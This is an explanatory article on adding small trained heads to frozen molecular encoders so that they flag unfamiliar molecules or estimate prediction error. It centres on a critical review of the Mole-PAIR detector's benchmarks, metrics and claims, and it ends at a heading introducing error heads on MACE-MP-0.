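# Reliability heads on frozen molecular models

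## Frozen encoders, small heads and unfamiliar molecules

Molecular property prediction uses a computer model to estimate how a chemical compound behaves, for example whether it dissolves in water, damages the liver or binds to a given protein, without measuring it. Drug developers use the estimates to decide which compounds to make and test. Measurements are expensive, so the datasets that pair molecules with measured properties tend to be small. *MiniMol* (Kläser, Banaszewski and colleagues, 2024) used 22 datasets of drug-related properties, ranging in size from 475 to 13,130 molecules.

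A common response is to split the model in two. The larger part, the encoder, is a neural network that maps a molecule to a fixed-length list of numbers, its embedding. Developers first train ("pretrain") the encoder on a large collection of molecules, using whatever labels are available at that scale. The smaller part, the head, predicts the property of interest from the embedding. MiniMol is an encoder with 10 million weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Kläser and colleagues pretrained it on about 6 million molecules and some 3,300 tasks, from quantum-chemical calculations to effects on living cells. In the example on its page in PyPI, the Python package index, MiniMol converts each molecule from a line of text into a vector of 512 numbers.

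Predictors can be confidently wrong about molecules unlike those in their training data. Suppose a team trains a predictor on compounds already tested against HIV, then runs it over a library of untested ones. The top-ranked compound has a ring system that occurs nowhere in the training data, and the predictor gives it a 97% probability of being active. Chemists then devise a synthesis, make the compound and test it. If it turns out to be inactive, they have wasted that work and passed over another compound they could have tested instead. *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives wasted synthesis and testing on a new ring system as a typical result of such errors. A prediction of 55% would have done much less harm, because the team would have treated it as a guess.

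### From molecule to embedding

Encoders take molecules in different forms, the simplest of which is a line of text. In SMILES, the standard notation, acetic acid is CC(=O)O, and a network designed for language can process the characters much as it would process words. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes the drawback that one molecule has many valid spellings. CCO and OCC are both ethanol, and a text encoder has to learn that they are the same.

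A 2D graph avoids this problem. Atoms become nodes, bonds become edges, and each atom $i$ starts with a vector $a_i$ that describes its element, charge and so on. The network then updates every atom from its neighbours, round after round:

$$a_i^{(k+1)} = U\Big(a_i^{(k)},\ \sum_{j \in N(i)} M\big(a_i^{(k)}, a_j^{(k)}, b_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of atoms bonded to atom $i$, $b_{ij}$ describes the bond, and $U$ and $M$ are small learned functions. After the last round, the network pools the atom vectors into the embedding, for example by adding them up. MiniMol works this way, with 16 rounds.

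Other encoders take the 3D positions of the atoms, which matter for properties that depend on shape, such as how a compound fits a protein. Software has to generate these positions first, and a flexible molecule has several plausible shapes. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning* (Praski, Adamczyk and Czech, 2025) compares 24 pretrained networks, including Uni-Mol, a transformer that works on 3D structures, with four older, hand-designed representations.

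Praski and colleagues froze every encoder, meaning that they left its weights as pretraining had set them, and trained the same simple classifiers on each encoder's embeddings across 25 datasets. The main baseline was ECFP, a "fingerprint" that counts the small fragments in a molecule and involves no learning. Only one pretrained network, CheMeleon, beat ECFP, and it had no definite advantage on 11 further datasets.

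A poor result from a frozen encoder may also be partly due to the head. In *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints*, Money-Kyrle, Dablander and colleagues (2026) found that their pretrained embeddings did worse than a version of ECFP on two datasets with boosted decision trees as the head, but better on both with kernel ridge regression.

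### Three ways to build on an encoder

Write $f_\theta$ for an encoder with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ for the values those weights have after pretraining. The training data are molecules $x_i$ with measured properties $y_i$, and $L$ is a loss that grows with the prediction error. Training a head $g$ with weights $\phi$ on a frozen encoder means solving

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i L\big(g_\phi(f_{\theta_0}(x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

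Only $\phi$ changes. When the head is linear, $g_\phi(h) = w^\top h + b$, the procedure goes by the name of linear probing. Full fine-tuning starts from the same $\theta_0$ but lets everything move:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi} \sum_i L\big(g_\phi(f_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

A side head suits a team that already has a working predictor and wants to add something to it, such as a warning. The team keeps the encoder and the existing head (with weights $\phi_0$) as they are and trains a new head $s$, with weights $\psi$, on the same embedding:

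$$\hat{y}(x) = g_{\phi_0}(f_{\theta_0}(x)), \qquad u(x) = s_\psi(f_{\theta_0}(x)).$$

Nothing passes from $s$ back into $g$, so the prediction $\hat{y}$ does not change, and $u$ is returned with it. Mole-PAIR, a small network that He and colleagues train to score unfamiliar molecules above familiar ones, can serve as a side head. In-line adapters instead insert small trained weights into the network's own computation, so they can change $\hat{y}$ even though $\theta_0$ stays intact.

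These choices differ first in how many labels they need. A linear head on 512 numbers has 513 weights to fit, whereas full fine-tuning of MiniMol adds 10 million more. Kläser and colleagues expect less overfitting (memorising the training examples) when only the head can change. But even a small head needs data. In *The Few-Shot Unreliability of Molecular Foundation Models*, Wijaya and Babaei tested three pretrained models on nine drug-property tasks with between 10 and 1,000 training molecules. With fewer than 100 molecules, frozen embeddings did not meaningfully improve on always predicting the training average, and they did worse than fingerprints at every training size. When data were scarce, a statistical projection of the embeddings onto a few informative directions closed most of the gap with fingerprints. This suggests that the embeddings contain the relevant information but a handful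 of examples is too few to find it.

A side head that flags unfamiliar molecules can be trained without property measurements, using only molecules labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Somebody has to choose the unfamiliar examples, and the head may work badly on kinds of molecule that were left out. A side head that estimates the size of the prediction error needs measurements to calculate the errors it learns from.

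Full fine-tuning takes much more computing than training a small head on a frozen encoder, because it runs every training molecule forwards and backwards through the whole encoder many times. *Towards Faster and More Compact Foundation Models for Molecular Property Prediction* describes the time and resources needed to fine-tune JMP, a recent model, as considerable even on small datasets. Kläser and colleagues trained each of their heads in one to ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

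The main practical attraction of freezing is that the encoder has to process each molecule only once. A laboratory can compute the embeddings for its whole collection, store them, and train a solubility head, a toxicity head and a warning head on the same file. An embedding of 512 numbers, at four bytes each, takes about 2 kilobytes, so a million molecules fit in roughly 2 gigabytes. A laboratory that fine-tunes separately for ten properties has to maintain ten encoders and run each new molecule through all of them.

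A changed model also needs re-validation, which means showing again that it can be trusted. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) covers models that predict a property from chemical structure, known to regulators as quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs). It tells assessors who have a different version of a model from the one under review to investigate any difference in its outputs. Full fine-tuning can change every output, so by that standard the whole predictor needs checking again. A new head on a frozen encoder needs its own validation but does not change the other heads. A side head adds a warning without changing the existing predictions. The way people use the predictor may still change. If staff discard every flagged molecule, for example, the original accuracy figure no longer describes the molecules that remain.

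### Kinds of unfamiliarity

A molecule is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same population as the reference training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, if it comes from a different one. The label therefore depends on which training data is the reference. An encoder pretrained on millions of molecules may well have processed a compound that is unfamiliar relative to the few hundred examples used to train a particular head. Money-Kyrle and colleagues warn that this earlier exposure can make a model appear better on new chemistry than it is.

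Researchers usually create unfamiliar test sets by holding back whole groups of molecules. In *DrugOOD*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built 96 datasets this way from ChEMBL, a public database of laboratory measurements on drug-like compounds. Researchers in this field commonly group molecules in three ways.

In a scaffold shift, the test molecules have core ring structures that the training molecules lack. The usual way to find a molecule's core is to remove the side chains and keep the rings and the links between them. Aspirin and ibuprofen both reduce to a single benzene ring, so they always fall in the same set, training or test, while caffeine, which has two fused rings, can fall in the other. In a size shift, the test molecules have more or fewer atoms than the training molecules. In an assay shift, the measurements come from a different laboratory experiment. An encoder whose only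 input is the molecule has no information about the experiment, so a detector can pick up an assay shift only to the extent that different experiments test different kinds of molecules.

### Scores that need no trained detector

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Several standard scores use an existing classifier or stored embeddings and need no additional training.

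Maximum class probability is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, $\max_c p(y=c \mid x)$, and a low value is taken as a sign of unfamiliarity. Mahalanobis distance, $\min_c (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$, measures how far an embedding $h$ lies from the nearest class average $\mu_c$. It uses the covariance $\Sigma$ of the training embeddings to give less weight to directions in which they vary more. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from an embedding to its $k$-th closest neighbour among the stored training embeddings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) first rescales all embeddings to the same length, then sets the threshold so that a large share of the familiar data, typically 95%, passes, which requires no unfamiliar examples.

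Two numbers are the usual way to grade a detector. Take six molecules with these scores, where higher means more unfamiliar:

| Molecule | True group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | familiar | 0.1 |
| B | familiar | 0.3 |
| C | familiar | 0.6 |
| D | unfamiliar | 0.4 |
| E | unfamiliar | 0.7 |
| F | unfamiliar | 0.9 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar molecule scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Pairing each unfamiliar molecule (D, E and F) with each familiar one (A, B and C) gives nine pairs. D scores higher than A and B but lower than C, while E and F score higher than all three. The detector therefore ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

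FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar molecules accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. With only three familiar molecules, reaching 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold must be just above 0.6. D is then accepted too, and FPR95 is 1/3. A detector that scores at random would have an FPR95 of about 0.95.

AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. If C had scored 0.8 instead of 0.6, AUROC would fall only to 7/9, but the threshold would have to rise above 0.8, which would also let E pass as familiar and double FPR95 to 2/3. FPR95 depends heavily on the few strangest familiar molecules, and it is often closer to what a screening team cares about.

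He and colleagues ran a test much like the screening example above. They trained a classifier on frozen MiniMol embeddings of compounds from an HIV dataset, used its maximum class probability as the confidence score, and treated molecules with new scaffolds as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.408, which is worse than chance, because the classifier was usually more confident about a new-scaffold molecule than about a familiar one. The FPR95 was 0.953, so a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar molecules would also have accepted about 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

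### Is the input unfamiliar, or is the prediction wrong?

Chemists worried about the limits of their models well before pretrained encoders existed. They use the term "applicability domain" for the range of chemical structures and properties for which a model can make reliable predictions. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list "a defined domain of applicability" third among five things that should accompany a model submitted to regulators. The accompanying note explains that these models simplify, and so are bound to fail for some kinds of structure or mechanism.

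The 2023 framework has assessors check whether a substance lies within the domain, and then, separately, whether the individual prediction is reliable. This added distinction is important for warning heads. The OECD gives the example of models that search a molecule for fragments with known effects. Such a model may predict "no effect" only because its training never covered the relevant fragment.

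Machine learning researchers arrived at much the same split. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) distinguished two related problems, predicting whether a classifier will get an example wrong and detecting whether the example comes from a different distribution. They tried maximum class probability on both. It did fairly well on average, but the probability itself could be badly misleading. A handwritten-digit classifier given random noise assigned it to a digit with 91% probability.

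Whether a molecule resembles the training data and whether its prediction is correct are separate questions. A molecule can closely resemble the training data and still get a wrong prediction, because a tiny structural change sometimes abolishes a drug's activity (chemists call this an activity cliff) or because the measurements were noisy. A molecule with a new scaffold can get a correct prediction if the property depends mostly on features it shares with familiar compounds. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues note that distance scores measure how far the data have shifted and need recalibration before they can serve as estimates of error.

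Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the standard scores do not properly measure even whether an input is unfamiliar. Class probability measures how uncertain a classifier is between the labels it has, and a network trained only on cats and dogs may label an airplane as one of them with high probability. Embedding distance measures how unusual the features are, but training on cats and dogs did not require the network to learn features that separate airplanes from pets. The objection applies most directly to classifiers trained only on familiar data. A head trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples has more information to use, provided that the frozen embedding preserves the difference between them.

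## The Mole-PAIR head for flagging unfamiliar molecules

He and colleagues presented Mole-PAIR, a head of this kind, in a September 2025 preprint as a way to add a warning signal to an existing molecular model with little computation. They tested it on frozen embeddings from MiniMol, which uses 2D graphs, and Uni-Mol, which uses 3D structures. Both encoders produce 512 numbers per molecule. The head passes these through a layer of 256 units and a layer of 128 units to a single output, the score. With one weight per connection and one offset per unit, it has 131,328 + 32,896 + 129 = 164,353 trainable weights, less than 2% of the 10 million in MiniMol.

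### Training on pairs

The obvious way to train such a head is one molecule at a time, pushing the output towards 1 for unfamiliar molecules and towards 0 for familiar ones. He and colleagues train on pairs instead. Each pair has one familiar molecule $x_{in}$ and one unfamiliar molecule $x_{out}$, and the loss depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$\Delta = s(x_{out}) - s(x_{in}), \qquad L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)\big], \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

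The loss is small when the unfamiliar molecule scores well above the familiar one, and it grows as the order reverses. AUROC is the share of familiar-unfamiliar pairs that a detector puts in the right order, so the loss is a smooth stand-in for the metric. AUROC itself changes in jumps, so it can't be used directly for gradient-based training. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Mole-PAIR treats every familiar molecule as "preferred" to every unfamiliar one, so it needs no human preference judgments.

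Pairing also increases the number of examples. 2,000 molecules from each group can form 4 million pairs, although these pairs still contain information about only 4,000 molecules.

A small example shows what one training step does. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers and the head is linear, with weights $w = (2, -1)$. A familiar molecule with embedding $(1, 0)$ scores 2, and an unfamiliar one with embedding $(0, 1)$ scores −1. The gap is −3, so the pair is in the wrong order. Gradient descent changes the weights by

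$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,(h_{out} - h_{in}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $h$ stands for an embedding. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value behind the main results, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is 0.1 × σ(0.3), or 0.057. A step of size 1 therefore moves the weights to about $(1.943, -0.943)$. The familiar molecule now scores 1.943 and the unfamiliar one −0.943. The order is still wrong, but the gap has narrowed from −3 to −2.885.

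The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ determines how strongly each pair affects the weights, and $\beta$ determines how much that effect depends on the ordering. If the same pair had been in the right order, with a gap of +3, the factor would have been 0.043 instead of 0.057. With $\beta = 1$, it would have been 0.047 in the right order and 0.953 in the wrong order, a twentyfold difference.

He and colleagues describe this as self-correcting training, in which a pair "no longer consumes optimization effort" once the head ranks it confidently. Their own measurements at $\beta = 0.1$ show a much weaker effect, with correctly ranked pairs still taking up much of the training. On the EC50 data, misranked pairs influenced training only 14.7% more than correctly ranked ones under assay shift, 28.4% more under scaffold shift and 32.4% more under size shift.

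Part of the reason is a second term in the loss, a penalty on large scores:

$$L_{total} = L + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[s(x_{in})^2] + \mathbb{E}[s(x_{out})^2]\big)$$

Because $L$ depends only on the gaps between scores, adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, and the scores could drift during training. The penalty keeps them near zero and limits how far apart the two groups can move. If a head could score every familiar molecule at $-a$ and every unfamiliar one at $+a$, the total loss would be lowest at $a \approx 2$ with $\lambda = 0.01$, the value in the team's experiments on $\beta$. The gap would then be about 4, and the gradient from each correctly ordered pair would still be 80% as large as the gradient from a tied pair.

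The best settings varied with the kind of shift. On EC50, scaffold detection did best at $\beta = 5$ and assay detection at $\beta = 0.5$, while size detection was nearly perfect throughout. The scaffold result was also sensitive to $\lambda$, peaking at 0.05 and then falling sharply. Anyone adopting the method would have to tune both numbers using examples of the kind of unfamiliar molecule they expect to meet. The best scaffold AUROC in the experiments on $\beta$ was about 0.953, but the main results give 0.970 with $\beta = 0.1$, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs.

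### Data and results

The test data come from two collections. DrugOOD supplies measurements of EC50 (the concentration at which a compound has half its maximum effect) and IC50 (the concentration that halves the activity of its target). GOOD, a benchmark of graph datasets with deliberate distribution shifts, supplies three sets of molecules: HIV, which covers inhibition of the virus; PCBA, which covers 128 assays; and ZINC, which covers a property related to solubility.

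For each DrugOOD split, He and colleagues used 2,000 familiar and 2,000 unfamiliar molecules for training and another 1,000 of each for testing. For GOOD, they used 5,000 of each for training and 2,000 of each for testing. They also used smaller validation sets of 600 or 1,500 molecules per group.

They compared Mole-PAIR with six scores that need no unfamiliar examples. To compute these scores, they trained a small classifier on the same frozen embeddings to predict the property in question. Three scores use the classifier's outputs: maximum class probability, ODIN and energy. ODIN changes the input slightly and flattens the probabilities before taking the maximum, while energy combines all the raw outputs into one number. The other three, Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and local outlier factor, use positions in the classifier's last hidden layer. Local outlier factor compares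 how crowded a molecule's surroundings are with those of its neighbours.

The table gives the AUROC of whichever baseline did best on each split, followed by both metrics for Mole-PAIR.

| Split | MiniMol: best baseline AUROC | MiniMol: Mole-PAIR AUROC | MiniMol: Mole-PAIR FPR95 | Uni-Mol: best baseline AUROC | Uni-Mol: Mole-PAIR AUROC | Uni-Mol: Mole-PAIR FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC50 size | 0.855 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
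| IC50 size | 0.765 | 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.759 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| HIV size | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.860 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| PCBA size | 0.735 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.690 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| ZINC size | 0.688 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.686 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| EC50 scaffold | 0.685 | 0.970 | 0.178 | 0.748 | 0.965 | 0.178 |
| IC50 scaffold | 0.655 | 0.983 | 0.084 | 0.717 | 0.977 | 0.139 |
| HIV scaffold | 0.562 | 0.777 | 0.624 | 0.594 | 0.728 | 0.736 |
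| PCBA scaffold | 0.642 | 0.924 | 0.348 | 0.568 | 0.875 | 0.515 |
| ZINC scaffold | 0.638 | 0.614 | 0.925 | 0.645 | 0.549 | 0.949 |
| EC50 assay | 0.572 | 0.711 | 0.823 | 0.599 | 0.650 | 0.869 |
| IC50 assay | 0.614 | 0.660 | 0.861 | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.890 |

Mole-PAIR beats all six baselines on 11 of the 12 splits with either encoder, often by a wide margin. Its results are nearly perfect on the size splits, range from excellent to poor on the scaffold splits, and are only moderately better than chance on the assay splits. The head did better with MiniMol than with Uni-Mol on all seven scaffold and assay splits, so Uni-Mol's 3D information brought no visible benefit.

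The exception is ZINC scaffold, where Mole-PAIR does worse than simple distance scores. With MiniMol it reached 0.614, against 0.638 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.636 for nearest neighbours. With Uni-Mol the gap was larger, 0.549 against 0.645. The authors nonetheless write that the method "consistently surpasses all baselines".

The paper's description of the assay splits contains a more serious error. According to the text, Mole-PAIR lowers FPR95 on these splits from above 0.90 to below 0.20, but the values in the table are between 0.823 and 0.890. FPR95 fell below 0.20 only on the size splits and the two DrugOOD scaffold splits. The headline percentages are relative gains, so the "24.3%" for assay shift is a rise in AUROC from 0.572 to 0.711.

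Repeated runs gave very similar results. With MiniMol, the standard deviation of Mole-PAIR's AUROC never exceeded 0.004. But a single random seed fixed which molecules went into each set, so this figure covers only variation between training runs, not how much the result would change with another sample of molecules. It is also unclear which data the team used, because the text names the "general" DrugOOD subsets, which include the noisiest measurements, while the table of dataset statistics lists the much smaller and cleaner "core" subsets.

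### How much of this is molecular size?

The near-perfect size results follow almost directly from how the benchmark defines the groups. For a size split, Ji and colleagues put all molecules with the same number of atoms in one domain, sort the domains by that number, and cut the sorted list into training, validation and test portions at roughly 6:2:2. In the DrugOOD sets, the largest molecules go into training and the smaller ones into the unfamiliar sets. Because no atom count occurs on both sides of a cut, a rule that flags every molecule with fewer atoms than the cut-off would score an AUROC of exactly 1 without an encoder or any training.

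A result of 1.000 shows that the frozen embeddings preserve molecular size and that a small head can extract it. The baselines' failure on this easy test is more informative, because it shows that confidence and distance scores can miss even an obvious difference.

Scaffold splits in DrugOOD have a related problem. Ji and colleagues group molecules by scaffold, then order the scaffolds by molecular size before splitting the data, because this ordering widens the gap in performance. The unfamiliar molecules therefore tend to be smaller as well as have new ring systems. A detector could reach a good AUROC on such a split by using mostly size and little information about ring systems.

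In *GOOD*, Gui, Li and colleagues describe sorting molecules by domain and dividing the list, but they don't mention ordering scaffolds by size. Mole-PAIR did worse on their scaffold splits, scoring 0.924 on PCBA, 0.777 on HIV and 0.614 on ZINC with MiniMol, compared with 0.970 and 0.983 on DrugOOD. This would be expected if size accounts for part of the DrugOOD scores, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure. Matching familiar and unfamiliar molecules on atom count before testing would show whether it does.

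It would also help to test the same head on plain fingerprints, since Wijaya and Babaei found that these beat frozen embeddings at predicting drug properties. If the head detected new scaffolds just as well with fingerprints, its performance would be due to the labelled examples rather than the pretrained encoder.

Assay shift has neither advantage. Ji and colleagues sort assays by the number of molecules tested, so the large assays go into training and the small ones into the unfamiliar data. Large assays are often automated screens of big compound collections, and small ones can be quite different. Some of this difference presumably shows in the compounds, which would explain an AUROC above 0.5, but the embedding contains no information about the experiment.

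The weakness matters because assay shift harms predictions nearly as much as scaffold shift does. When Ji and colleagues trained graph networks to predict activity on the general IC50 data, AUROC fell from 0.852 on familiar molecules to 0.676 on new scaffolds and 0.699 on new assays. Yet on IC50 data Mole-PAIR separates new scaffolds almost perfectly and new assays hardly at all, so how easily a head detects a shift is a poor guide to how much harm the shift does.

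### The advantage of seeing outliers

Mole-PAIR was trained on thousands of molecules labelled as unfamiliar. The six baselines had no such examples, though they used property labels, which Mole-PAIR does not. Training a detector on example outliers is a well-established technique called outlier exposure, but it changes the task. The head can learn from the outliers in which direction unfamiliar inputs differ, whereas a detector trained without them has to rely on an assumption about it.

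On the HIV size split with MiniMol, the energy score has an AUROC of 0.167. Reversing its sign would raise that to 0.833, because every wrongly ordered pair would become a correct one. The score contained a good deal of information about size, but its sign was wrong. Even a handful of labelled outliers would have exposed the mistake, but none of the baselines had access to any.

The distance baselines were also handicapped because He and colleagues computed them in the property classifier's 64-unit last hidden layer, while Mole-PAIR received all 512 numbers of the original embedding. A layer trained to predict activity may not retain a molecule's size or scaffold. Nearest-neighbour distance on the original embedding would have been the fairer comparison, though it might have done better or worse.

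In the formal set-up, the training and test outliers come from the same distribution, $D_{out}$. The experiments therefore measure how well the head recognises new examples of the kind of unfamiliar molecule it was trained on, which is much easier than recognising unfamiliar molecules in general.

It is less clear whether the actual molecules were separate. He and colleagues do not state which of the benchmarks' official sets supplied the training outliers. Neither benchmark provides unfamiliar molecules for training, only one unfamiliar set for validation and one for testing. For HIV scaffold, Gui and colleagues list 4,113 molecules in the validation set and 4,108 in the test set, or 8,221 in total. Mole-PAIR's stated samples total 8,500 (5,000 + 1,500 + 2,000), which is more than the two sets contain.

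The official validation set is therefore too small to supply 5,000 training outliers, and the two sets together are 279 short of the total. The size split has even fewer molecules. Either the real samples were smaller than stated, some molecules appear more than once, or the outliers came from another part of the dataset. If the same molecules were used in both training and testing, the HIV results would look better than they should. DrugOOD has enough molecules for separate sources, but that does not prove the team used them.

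The paper also reports results for each head only on the kind of shift it was trained on. For example, it doesn't report how a head trained on size outliers performs on scaffold outliers. The EC50 data includes all three kinds of shift, which would have allowed nine combinations, but the paper reports only the three in which the training and test shifts match.

A head trained on outliers that are smaller than the familiar molecules may learn that fewer atoms means more unfamiliar. It could then give its lowest unfamiliarity score to a molecule larger than any in the training data. It could just as easily fail to flag a molecule of ordinary size with a strange ring system. Neither failure would show up in the published results.

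In one common situation the reliance on outliers does little harm. A laboratory that is about to screen a particular library can use a sample of that library as its "unfamiliar" examples, with no measurements needed, and the molecules it will then have to judge come from the same source. Some of the sample will really be familiar. In principle this does not spoil the ranking. If a fraction $\pi$ of the library is unfamiliar, the density of library molecules relative to familiar ones is

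$$\frac{p_{lib}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)},$$

which rises whenever $p_{out}/p_{in}$ rises. A head that learns to tell the library from the training set therefore ranks molecules in the same order as one trained on correctly labelled outliers. When $\pi$ is small the difference is faint, and the head needs many more examples to find it. The laboratory would also have to retrain the head for each new library, which takes little effort with stored embeddings.

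### Is the pairwise loss necessary?

He and colleagues attribute much of their success to training on pairs. They argue that losses that treat each molecule separately require the scores to be right in absolute terms, while AUROC depends only on their order. They support this with a proof that, given enough data and a flexible enough head, minimising the pairwise loss produces the best possible ranking. The proof is sound, but under the same conditions, minimising binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for telling two classes apart, also produces the best possible ranking.

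To see why, let $q(x)$ be the probability that a molecule with embedding $x$ is unfamiliar, in a pool with equal numbers of both groups. Cross-entropy gives a score $s$ the expected loss

$$-\,q \log \sigma(s) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(s) - q$, which is zero when

$$s_{BCE}(x) = \log \frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}.$$

For the pairwise loss, the proof shows that the ideal gap between two molecules $x$ and $x'$ is

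$$s(x') - s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \frac{q(x')}{1-q(x')} - \log \frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}\right].$$

The scores that give every pair its ideal gap are

$$s_{pair}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,s_{BCE}(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is any constant. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant cannot change an order. Take three molecules with a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of being unfamiliar. The ideal cross-entropy scores are −2.2, 0 and 2.2. The ideal pairwise scores at $\beta = 0.1$ are −22, 0 and 22, give or take a constant. Both rankings have the same AUROC, the highest that any detector could achieve from these embeddings. If the two groups are unequal in number, the cross-entropy scores all move by the same amount and the order again stays as it was.

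Any advantage of the pairwise loss must therefore come from training with limited data, a limited head or imperfect optimisation. Such an advantage is quite possible, because a small head that cannot match $q(x)$ everywhere might approximate it more usefully when its loss depends only on order. This has to be tested by experiment, and the paper contains one relevant comparison.

That comparison plots the scores of familiar and unfamiliar molecules on IC50 scaffold for heads trained with three losses. A pairwise hinge loss, which stops pushing a pair apart once its gap exceeds a set margin, separates the two groups clearly. Under the two losses that treat molecules one by one, the groups overlap heavily. This is some evidence that training on pairs helps, but it comes from a single split. The plot also doesn't test Mole-PAIR, which uses a logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The heavy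 overlap is surprising because the embeddings allow an AUROC of 0.98 on this split, and badly chosen training settings could explain it as well as an unsuitable loss could. Training the same 164,353 weights on the same labelled molecules with cross-entropy and filling in the results table again would settle whether pairs help, and would take little compute.

Two other comparisons are missing, one of them with detectors designed for molecules. *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs*, by Shen, Wang and colleagues, presents a detector based on diffusion models, which are networks trained to reconstruct data from noise. He and colleagues cite this paper but do not test against its detector. They say they aimed to improve existing pretrained models rather than to outperform specialised methods, and they object that such methods tend to work only with particular architectures.

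The other missing comparison is with a fine-tuned encoder. The encoder stays frozen in every experiment, for both Mole-PAIR and the baselines. The results show that a head can get a lot out of frozen embeddings when it has labelled outliers. They don't show whether also updating the encoder would raise the weak assay scores or damage something else. The same pairwise loss could be used with a frozen or a fine-tuned encoder.

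### What the error rates mean in a screen

Suppose a company screens 100,000 molecules, of which 10% are unfamiliar, and sets the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar ones. Of the 90,000 familiar molecules, 4,500 are then wrongly flagged. The detector's FPR95 determines how many of the 10,000 unfamiliar molecules are wrongly accepted. The table compares two results for Mole-PAIR with MiniMol, an FPR95 of 0.178 on EC50 scaffold and 0.823 on EC50 assay.

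| | Scaffold shift | Assay shift |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar molecules flagged | 8,220 | 1,770 |
| Unfamiliar molecules accepted | 1,780 | 8,230 |
| Familiar molecules flagged by mistake | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 28% |
| Unfamiliar share of accepted molecules | 2.0% | 8.8% |

In the scaffold case the flag is useful. It removes more than four fifths of the unfamiliar molecules and cuts their share of the accepted molecules from 10% to 2%, while setting aside one familiar molecule in twenty. In the assay case it also sets aside one familiar molecule in twenty, but most unfamiliar molecules get through, and nearly three flags in four are false alarms. Random flags would be right 10% of the time, so the head does add information, but hardly enough to base a decision on.

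These figures depend strongly on the proportion of unfamiliar molecules. The test sets contain equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar molecules, and with that mixture 94% of the flags in the scaffold case would be right. If only 1% of the library were unfamiliar, the same detector and threshold would flag 822 unfamiliar molecules and 4,950 familiar ones, so only 14% of the flags would be right. AUROC and FPR95 are identical in all three situations, so a team needs a rough estimate of the mixture in its own library to judge from a published score how useful the detector would be.

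The threshold accepts 95% of familiar molecules only if the familiar molecules in the library resemble the ones the team used to set it. A team can check this using only molecules it already knows well.

Even a correct flag indicates only that a molecule belongs to the unfamiliar group. He and colleagues motivate Mole-PAIR with confident but wrong predictions, which they call chemical hallucination, and conclude that the head addresses the problem directly. But none of their metrics depends on whether a prediction was right. To support their conclusion, they would need to run a property predictor alongside the head, discard the flagged molecules, and check whether this lowers the error rate among the rest more than discarding the same number at random or by the predictor's own confidence.

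## Extra output heads that estimate error in atomistic models

Atomistic models make such a test possible because researchers can compute a reference answer for any structure and compare the warning with the actual error. These models take the elements and positions of a group of atoms and predict their total energy and the force on each atom. The reference answers come from quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), which are far slower than the models. An atomistic foundation model is pretrained on so many materials that chemists can use it on new ones without further training. Batatia, Shi and colleagues (2025) described a well-established example, MACE-MP-0.

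Most users run simulations with these models. The model predicts the forces, the program moves every atom a tiny distance, and the cycle repeats. In *Benchmarking on-the-Fly Machine Learning Force Fields for Ion Hydration*, one MACE-MP-0 simulation of ions in water covered 50 picoseconds in steps of 1 femtosecond, or 50,000 rounds of predictions. Each round starts from the positions produced by the last, so a wrong force can push the atoms into an arrangement for which the model is even less reliable. The program gives no error message, and the output may look like any other simulation. Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs leads to unphysical structures in simulations, according to *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023).

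Mole-PAIR scores how unfamiliar an input is, whereas the heads in this section estimate the size of the prediction error. The estimate has the same units as the prediction, which for forces are electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å).

### Eight new heads on MACE-MP-0

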